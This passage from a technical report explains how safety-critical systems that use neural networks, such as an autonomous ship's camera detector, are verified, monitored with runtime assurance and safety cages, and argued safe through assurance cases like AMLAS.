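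For larger networks, many verifiers use linear bound propagation, which carries formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the layers instead of plain numbers. In this example, it gives the exact answer. But when a neuron's sum z could be positive or negative, no single linear formula fits, so the verifier bounds the neuron's output between straight lines. If z ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, the upper line is 0.875(z + 0.1). At z = 0, this line gives 0.0875, but the neuron's output is 0. Such gaps can add up over many layers.

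If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into pieces and bounds each piece separately. Cutting the range of x₁ into three makes even the interval method work:

| Range of x₁ | Lowest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 to 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

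Splitting x₂ instead would never work, because the piece containing x₂ = 0.6 would still have a lower bound of −0.1. A verifier therefore has to choose its splits well. It also has to balance speed against precision, since looser bounds are quicker to calculate but require more pieces. An image has too many pixels to split them all, so verifiers often split on neurons, treating "the sum is positive" and "the sum is negative" as separate cases.

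### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. The prototype's developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It gave a score to each of five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

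Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out faults between the simulated points. A verifier also cannot check every combination of neuron states, because 300 neurons that can each be on or off have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10 percent of the neurons, the bounds on the network's variables often determined which case applied to each of the others.

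Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved for all 42 networks tested that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within the ranges they specified. They also proved a property about distant and much slower aircraft for 41 networks, which took 110 hours, but their attempts timed out on the other four.

The researchers also found counterexamples. One showed a disagreement between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. One property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reached an answer, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the property had not allowed for that.

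Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Part of the argument is that a network can represent a logic puzzle. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "a or b or not c". The formula

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. It needs only one ReLU. A network can add up many such conditions, with extra neurons to reject inputs between 0 and 1. The question of whether its output can reach the number of conditions is then the question of whether the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle quickly, so nobody knows how to verify every network quickly. This is a statement about the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

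### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools from 11 teams, with 3,373 problems in the main track. The previous year's contest had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

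Three tools solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems, including the ones on which Reluplex had timed out. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 proofs mentioned above.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It solved 94 percent of the main track. Vibecheck came second with 92 percent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 79 percent.

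The results for α,β-CROWN vary widely between problem sets:

| Problem set | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
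| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 has about seven times as many weights as the ship's camera network, so size alone does not make a network impossible to verify. Difficulty also depends on how much the input is allowed to vary, and some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change. Transformers are harder to verify than their size suggests because they contain operations that linear bounds enclose less tightly than a ReLU. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign problems, most of which had counterexamples. The traffic-sign networks store nearly all their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory.

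One problem set resembles the ship's task. It uses a simplified version of the YOLO object detector and requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object, with enough confidence, under any change to the image within a limit. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases. But the images are only 52 by 52 pixels, or about 8,000 numbers, compared with 6.2 million in a frame from the ship's camera.

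Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but they may lose accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen used such training for one of the competition's problem sets. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one of these networks classified 57 percent of test images correctly. For 35 percent, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value would alter the answer. With a limit of 2 steps, Kaulen's best-certified network classified 84 percent correctly, with proofs for 66 percent. The ordinary network in Dong and colleagues' experiment was right 91.5 percent of the time. On a ship, a proof about tiny changes would not justify using a network that missed more boats in clean images.

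### From the network to the vehicle

To prove that two aircraft will not collide, a verifier has to analyze the network and the aircraft together over time, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. A proof that the network gives the right advice is not enough. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Bak and Tran, which reported that the early ACAS Xu networks were unsafe when they repeatedly steered an aircraft.

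Reachability analysis does this with sets of states instead of single runs:

1. Start with every position and speed the vehicle might have.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give anywhere in that set.
3. Use a model of the vehicle to bound where it could be one time step later.
4. Repeat from the new set, and check that no set along the way includes an unsafe state.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 systems of this kind. All four proved that a car with a 100-neuron controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. Each tool took less than four seconds, although one used a simplified version of the control loop.

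In another problem, an aircraft was descending from about 130 feet above a second one. It had to stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds while networks advised the pilot. If the pilot always responded with middling acceleration, three tools proved that the aircraft would keep this distance at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always responded in the worst permitted way, the two tools that tried this version could prove only the slowest descent safe.

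These controllers have no more than about 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs. Even so, the overestimate at each step becomes part of the starting set for the next, and the bounds can grow until they are useless. This happened to one tool on a spacecraft-docking problem that no tool has solved. Simulations looked fine, but the bounds on position kept widening. For a small drone, another tool could find a proof only after shrinking the range of starting positions and speeds to a hundredth of its original width.

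The way a network is trained can also make it faster to verify. Sasaki and colleagues include two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states. One tool took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### Proofs about a camera

Researchers could write the ACAS Xu properties as formulas because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. The corresponding property for the ship's camera network would have to cover every image of a small craft, and nobody can write a formula for that set.

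One solution is to leave the images out of the analysis and assume a limit on the camera system's errors. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treat the estimated position as the true position plus an error that can take any value within stated bounds. They then calculate whether the worst possible sequence of errors could make the vehicle unsafe. Their examples include an aircraft that taxis along a centre line using a camera on its wing.

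The ship provides a simpler example. Suppose it approaches a stationary boat and slows down as it gets closer. Every ten seconds, the controller sets the speed, in metres per second, to 0.01 times the estimated distance beyond 400 m. If the true distance is d and the error is e, the distance ten seconds later is

d − 0.1 × (d + e − 400).

Assume that e is always between −50 and 50 m. If the ship starts between 1,000 and 1,100 m away, it is between 935 and 1,035 m away after one step and between 876.5 and 976.5 m after two. It can never come closer than 350 m. From any distance of 350 m or more, the next distance is at least

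0.9 × 350 + 35 = 350 m.

That covers all future time, under the assumptions. To guarantee 400 m, the designers can make the ship aim for 450.

The result depends on the 50 m limit. As calculated earlier, an error of 5 pixels can make a boat one nautical mile away seem 468 m further off. With a limit of 468 m at every distance, the proof would not rule out a collision. But near 400 m the same 5-pixel error is only about 18 m, so a limit that tightens as the ship approaches would guarantee a distance of about 380 m.

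Lin and colleagues argue that the limits can always be made wide enough to cover every error met in use, though wider limits make the results more cautious. A missed kayak is hard to fit into this scheme, because the controller then has no distance to use and the ship carries on at full speed. The team would need a different assumption, such as that the network confirms every kayak before it is within one nautical mile, and could support that assumption only with tests and statistics. Still, the people testing the camera network can learn from the proof exactly what they need to show.

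Another approach keeps the images but replaces the real camera with a learned one. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network to produce an image from the vehicle's state. The controller must respond to this image as it would to the real one, but the two need not match pixel by pixel. The verifier can then analyse the learned camera and the controller together. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds inputs that vary the image for the same vehicle state.

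VNN-COMP includes a similar problem set in which one network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead and a second estimates the distance to it. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance used to generate the picture. The generator has only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12.

Such a proof covers only what the generator can draw, so it has the same weakness as the learned simulators described earlier.

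### Robust is not the same as correct

Many of the image proofs concern local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a chosen one. A network can be perfectly robust and still be wrong, for example if it never reports a boat or consistently mistakes a particular kayak for foam.

The regions are also small. In the vision transformer problems, each colour value can change by one step out of 255. If a white kayak on dark water moves sideways by a pixel, some values along its edge may change by more than 100. The proof therefore covers faint noise, including the adversarial examples described earlier if their changes are small enough, but it does not cover the kayak's movement.

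One VNN-COMP problem set covers a more realistic kind of change, the change in an image when an indoor camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. On the ship's 60-degree camera, that rotation would shift the picture by less than a hundredth of a pixel.

The developers of VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for writing properties, announced it in December 2025 on the mailing list *vnn-list*. Unlike the old format, it can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. For example, a ship's owner could ask whether a retrained camera network ever rejects a boat that the old one accepted, anywhere in a stated region. Ladner and colleagues report that every problem set in the main track came in both formats.

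In one of the new sets, tools checked ACAS Xu networks for violations of monotonicity, where an output moves the wrong way as an input changes. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. Checking richer properties can expose more faults, but someone still has to decide which properties matter for safety.

### Can anyone trust the verifier?

A proof is usually about exact arithmetic, while a processor rounds. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

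(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0,

but

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1.

Processors round the results of arithmetic, so two that add the same numbers in a different order can get different scores from the same network. The verifier may round too. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors in their verifier, Reluplex, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

Until 2026, VNN-COMP's judges allowed for rounding by slightly relaxing the limits in each property. One tool could then prove a property while another offered a counterexample, and both could count as right. The judges now require a counterexample to stay exactly within the permitted inputs, and they run it on a fixed software version. This settles disputes in the competition, but the ship's processor may still produce a slightly different output than that software does.

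Rounding matters less when the proof leaves a margin. The small network's output is always at least 0.1, so an error of a millionth would not affect the result. Storing the weights with fewer bits, as the team did for the ship's processor, causes larger changes. The team can either verify the version that will go on board or treat each weight as a range. If the 2 in y = 2h₁ − h₂ could be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, the output would still be at least 0.07. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can analyse changes to weights. PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for rounding correctly on ordinary processors.

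Verifiers also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the judges rejected 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. They also rejected one answer from α,β-CROWN, in a problem set designed to hide counterexamples from the usual searches.

A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have had a better method, but false proofs could have gone unnoticed because the people who set the problems had removed most of those with counterexamples.

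Some verifiers can now produce a proof that a separate program can check. The table of three ranges for the small network is a simple example of such a proof. A reader can confirm each lower bound and see that the ranges cover the whole region, without knowing how they were chosen. For a real network, the list of cases may be very long, but the checker can be much simpler than the verifier that found them. Ladner and colleagues cite work from 2022 to 2026 on such proofs, and their longer-term goal is to require them in the competition. With such a proof, a classification society could run the checker itself, without trusting the developer's verifier.

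## Can a safe system be built around a component that may fail?

Nobody can yet prove the camera network will find every kayak, so the ship's designers have to assume it will sometimes miss one. They can limit the consequences by surrounding the network with simpler parts. Those parts then need the strongest evidence, and the network can meet a lower target.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, and a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in control. On a ship with a learned controller, the cycle would run like this:

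1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the ship could be at the next check if it follows that command.
3. If the backup could still keep the ship safe from there, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.
4. The learned controller gets control back once the ship is well clear.

The monitor must hand over control while the backup still has room to avoid a collision. Suppose the backup turns the ship 45°, which takes 90 seconds. To pass a stationary boat at 400 m, the ship must finish the turn at least 400 / sin 45° = 566 m away. At 12 knots it covers 555 m during the turn, so the backup must start turning at least 1,121 m away. If the monitor checks every ten seconds, the ship can travel another 62 m between checks. The monitor must therefore hand over control at 1,183 m if the ship is still heading for the boat.

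Engineers can prove that a simple backup controller is safe without knowing anything about the learned controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the backup does not need to be proved safe in advance. At each step, the backup proposes a complete escape manoeuvre, and a monitor checks it before allowing the learned controller's next command. If the check fails, the system carries out the last manoeuvre that passed. In simulations, this design prevented collisions between F-16s whose neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

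These arguments depend on the monitor having the other boat's position. If the monitor gets that position from the camera network, it cannot respond to a kayak that the network has missed. A Simplex design therefore protects the ship from bad steering decisions much better than from missed detections.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

Researchers have tried runtime monitoring on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the right wing. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

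In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) ran 500 flight-simulator tests and used the results to train a monitor. The monitor was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. It used the weather, the time of day and the starting position to predict whether the aircraft would stray more than 2.5 m from the line. It gave most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors.

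With this monitor, the aircraft still left the line in many runs near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the paint. The researchers then added skid marks to the monitor's inputs. The new version handed control to a stand-in for a human driver after ten time steps on the marks, and the aircraft returned to the centre. The researchers had also weighted the training to reduce misses even if false alarms increased, but they report neither rate. The simulator could supply the location of the skid marks, but a real aircraft would have to detect them.

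At the aerospace company Collins, Darren Cofer's team built monitors that measure the aircraft's position without the network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three of them:

- One adds up GPS velocity readings to track the distance from the centreline.
- One finds the painted line with conventional image processing.
- One adds up acceleration measurements when neither of the others is available.

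The last is a stopgap because small errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds, which reaches 1.5 m after about 17 seconds.

A selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence, and another program commands the aircraft to go at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

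To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained it only on morning images and ran the system at four in the afternoon, then trained it only on afternoon images and ran the system at noon. Both times, the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the design can catch that kind of failure, but two demonstrations are too few to show how often it would miss one.

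Cofer asks whether the monitors and backup can be simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS can measure the distance to a line whose position is already in a database. The positions of kayaks in a strait are not in any database. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) applies runtime assurance to a learned planner for avoiding other aircraft, with a conventional planner as backup. That system receives the other aircraft's position by radio, but most kayaks do not transmit their position. Cofer expects vision to remain a challenge wherever the highest levels of assurance are necessary.

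### Safety cages

A safety cage is a set of rules that limits what a learned component can make the rest of the system do. Some rules block a command, while others force an action such as slowing down. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish guards that monitor the environment, the component's health and its behaviour. On the ship, these might check the visibility, look for a frozen camera image, and reject a detection if the boat appears to jump 500 m in a second.

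The European space industry's guidance, ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), gives the example of a lunar lander that uses a learned component to estimate its height above the surface and decide when to fire its engines. The lander wastes fuel if the engines fire too early and is destroyed if they fire too late. The handbook suggests running a less precise conventional algorithm alongside the learned one and comparing their results. A third program that decides between them can give the conventional algorithm more weight as the lander gets closer to the ground.

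The handbook also recommends, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." Another learned component could add failures of its own. Even with a conventional backup, the system may pass through unsafe states while control switches to the backup. For example, if a ship is halfway through a turn to pass behind a ferry, a sudden order to stop could leave it in another vessel's path.

A recent test on cars does give error figures. Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, in *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, combined satellite positioning with a camera system that uses neural networks. Their cage cuts off a source that breaks a fixed rule, such as a camera image staying frozen for two seconds. Otherwise it adjusts how much weight each source gets. They ran 360 simulated drives, each with one deliberate fault, and calculated the root-mean-square position error of each drive:

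| Positioning method | Median drive | Worst drive |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite only | 20.1 m | 3,140 m |
| Camera only | 16.2 m | 1,094 m |
| Both, with fixed weights | 6.1 m | 660 m |
| Both, with the safety cage | 4.9 m | 84 m |

The cage mainly prevented very large errors and did not perform better on every measure. The highest median error for any single drive was 75 m with the cage and 23 m with fixed weights. The researchers also tuned the cage on some of the test scenarios, which may make its results look better than they would on new ones. An error of 4.9 m is still larger than the width of a traffic lane.

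### Why two sensors may not be enough

Radar can back up the ship's cameras, and multiplying the two miss rates gives an impressive result. Suppose each sensor misses one encounter in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one encounter in a million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain. The rate becomes

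0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times worse. This is common-cause failure. A third sensor that fails in the same rain would hardly help, because nearly all of the total comes from the shared misses. Even if only 0.1 percent of misses had a shared cause, the rate would be double the independent figure.

The sensors don't need to share a fault for this to happen. Suppose 90 percent of encounters are easy and neither sensor ever misses them. The other 10 percent involve low wooden boats in rough water, and each sensor independently misses one in 100 of those. Each still misses one encounter in 1,000 overall, but both miss

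0.10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. In general, the rate for two channels is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulty, which measures whether the encounters that are hard for one are also hard for the other. If the hard encounters for the camera are easy for the radar, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than the simple product. Designers should therefore look for sensors with different weaknesses.

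*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases.

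Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. About half of the faults affected at least two programs, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities.

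Knight and Leveson caution that their experiment covered only one small application and that redundancy can still improve reliability. Littlewood and Rushby note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) that Airbus has long used separately designed software in its flight controls, apparently without a critical failure in the systems that use it. But nobody can assume that the versions fail independently and multiply their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify this assumption at the highest levels of reliability.

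The question has come up again because AI has made extra versions of a program easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with the idea. Versions written by the same AI model might share even more mistakes than the students' programs did. Likewise, two camera networks trained on the same Norwegian images would both lack examples of tropical fishing boats.

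### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so its assessors assumed it would sometimes fail. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

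Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it is in use. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

With two ordinary channels, a failure of A suggests that the situation is difficult, which makes a failure of B more likely. But whether B is free of faults does not depend on the situation, so the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B has a fault.

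The assessors must still allow for a mistake that affects both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. If C is the probability of such a mistake, the limit is approximately

C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure rate and 1 in 100 for the chance that B is imperfect. The product of the last two is 1 in 100,000, and adding C gives a total of 2 in 100,000. Lowering both channels' figures to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total just above 1 in 100,000.

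The argument has several conditions:

- B must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, preferably with a formal proof. A single relevant failure in testing destroys the claim.
- The estimate for A must come from tests that represent real use.
- C must cover everything the channels share, including sensors.
- The system must have a safe state that either channel can bring about.

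Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the first condition in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* by extending the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel.

A similar formula applies when a simple monitor checks a complex channel. Aviation guidelines have suggested that a Level A function, the most critical kind, could consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. This could matter for learned components because the draft aviation standard described earlier covers nothing more critical than Level C.

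The ship could have a short program that orders a turn whenever the radar reports an object within 1,183 m. Engineers might well prove the program correct, but it would still not order a turn for a kayak that returns no echo. Littlewood and Rushby would not treat that failure as a question of perfection, because a sensor works better in some encounters than in others. The product covers mistakes in the program's logic, so the radar's misses need a separate estimate.

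A monitor can also do harm while following its specification. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays for a while. The monitor's designers had assumed that a roll rate above 40° per second must mean faulty data, but the aircraft was rolling that fast.

### Recognising an unfamiliar image

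Another kind of monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. A common method uses the numbers that the network calculates internally. The team records the average μ and the typical spread s of each number zᵢ over the training images, then scores a new image by

D² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / sᵢ)².

A typical number adds about 1 to the score, and one that is three standard deviations from its average adds 9. If the total exceeds a threshold, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. Other methods use the network's confidence, or measure how much of the image is lost when it is compressed and rebuilt.

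*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates several points on a runway and estimates its own uncertainty. The system can reject the result if no single aircraft position fits all the points within that uncertainty. This works because the runway's shape is known, whereas a ship's monitor has no known shape to check a kayak against.

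The team can choose the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold so that, say, 1 percent of familiar images exceed it. At one image per second, that would still produce 864 false alarms a day. Waiting for ten alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but the ship would travel 62 m in the meantime.

The miss rate is much harder to establish because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. In a 2017 experiment, Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, a simple confidence threshold missed 34.7 percent of images from another collection, while their method missed 4.3 percent. But they had tuned their method using examples of unfamiliar images, and a ship's monitor may encounter something unlike the examples its developers chose.

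The detector therefore has to generalise too, and it can fail badly. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they had trained on.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not catch every missed boat. The network in the running example missed 3 percent of boats in a test set from the same waters as its training data, and most of the images of those missed boats would probably look familiar. The network might also handle some unfamiliar images correctly, and the alarm would then interrupt the ship unnecessarily.

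### When stopping is dangerous

All these designs need a safe action to take after an alarm. In open water the ship can slow down, hold position or call a remote operator. In a narrow channel, a ship that slows too much can lose steering, and the vessel behind may be unable to avoid it. If the ship is 60 m from the edge of the channel and the wind pushes it sideways at half a metre per second, it runs aground in two minutes.

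Each false alarm then carries its own risk. Suppose the monitor prevents one collision every 10,000 hours and raises a false alarm every 100 hours, so there are 100 unnecessary stops for each collision prevented. The monitor is well worth having if one stop in 1,000 causes an accident, but if one in 50 does, the stops cause two accidents for each one prevented. The monitor breaks even at one in 100, and the risk per stop could be higher than that in the channel and far lower at sea.

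Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer had calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its output unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and should rarely cause a false alarm.

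The team could require the decision to proceed to be made before the ship reaches the channel, where it can still stop safely. The ship would enter only if the cameras and radar were healthy, visibility was good and a remote operator was ready to take over. It might also need a tug alongside. If the cameras failed in the channel, the ship would have to continue at the lowest speed that kept it steerable, relying on radar and the operator until it reached a place to anchor. The team would need to show that the radar and operator could manage that passage without the cameras, including when the radar cannot detect a kayak.

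## How do authorities turn the evidence into an approval?

Before the ship can carry cargo through that channel, it needs approval from its flag state, the country where it is registered. The state's maritime authority often delegates the work to a classification society. The official reviewing the ship may receive test results for the camera network, logs of simulated encounters, a proof about the steering and a plan for stopping safely. Each of these depends on something outside it. For example, the proof applies only if the cameras find the boat, and the camera tests are only informative if the test images resemble the route.

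### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it deals only with safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require one.

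The case starts from a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the ship, the top claim might be that on its summer route in the fjords, in daylight and good visibility, it endangers small craft no more than a crewed ship of the same type would. Five smaller claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The required detection range lets the ship pass at 400 m | Turning calculation, simulations of the whole ship | The calculation assumed a stationary boat |
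| The camera network meets that requirement within its ODD | Tests on boats from separate voyages, with a rate for each type | The test set has few kayaks in heavy rain |
| The network on board is the one the team tested | Tests repeated on the ship's processor, version log | The owner may update it later |
| If the network misses a boat, the radar or the remote operator usually prevents a collision | Sea trials with the cameras switched off | Kayaks return weak radar echoes |
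| The ship notices when it leaves its ODD and reaches a fallback state safely | Staged failures at sea | Stopping is dangerous in a channel |

The argument is the explanation of why the top claim would be true if these five claims were true. An assessor can test it by crossing out a row. Without the fourth claim, no other claim covers the 3 percent of boats the network missed in its test. Without the first, the ship could still pass too close even if the network met its specification, as in the simulated crossing encounter.

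This layout also shows when evidence doesn't match its claim, such as when a team supports the second claim with only a per-image detection rate. If the owner moves the ship to the tropical strait, the top claim changes and the team has to check every row again.

Many developers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate shapes for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them. The diagram makes a long case easier to follow but doesn't strengthen a weak argument.

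### The six stages of AMLAS

A developer who has never written a safety case for a learned component can start from a template. The best-known is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. The pedestrian-crossing requirements described earlier come from its 2021 guidance. In the 2025 journal version, Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and a section of argument with blanks for the developer to fill in.

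1. **Scope.** The team takes the safety requirements for the whole car and works out what the sign detector must contribute. In the example, it must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of frames within 80 m, report a false one in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates these into measures that suit machine learning. The example requires a mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors, of at least 0.90. The detector must keep to this across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.
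3. **Data.** The images must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example the images came from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that don't apply there. It also adds synthetic images because it has too few of heavy rain.
4. **Learning.** The team logs its decisions and trains many candidate networks. It then chooses one that offers a good trade-off between missed signs and false alarms.
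5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the network test it on separate, deliberately difficult images, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. They may also prove how much simulated fog the network can tolerate on particular images.
6. **Deployment.** The team repeats the tests on the car's own hardware and plans how to monitor the detector in use.

The process can loop back. If the network fails in fog at stage 5, the team may return to stage 3 for more images.

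The second stage is probably the hardest to get right. In the worked example, a detector that found 90 percent of stop signs and never gave a false alarm would have an average precision of 0.90. It would meet the machine-learning requirement but could fall short of the original target of 95 percent. The original target also has a gap, because if the 95 percent is an average over all frames, the car could meet it and still miss one sign in twenty completely. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the translation, so a good reviewer should catch both problems.

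The data requirements are also demanding. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of the other conditions, for a total of 1,728 combinations. The team needs images of every combination that can occur.

The journal version relies on this illustrative example and on accounts of AMLAS in use elsewhere. One team applied it to a program that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, where clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe. Another applied it to emergency braking for pedestrians, and a third took a wildfire alert system through all six stages. Monitoring a prostate cancer diagnosis system after deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue.

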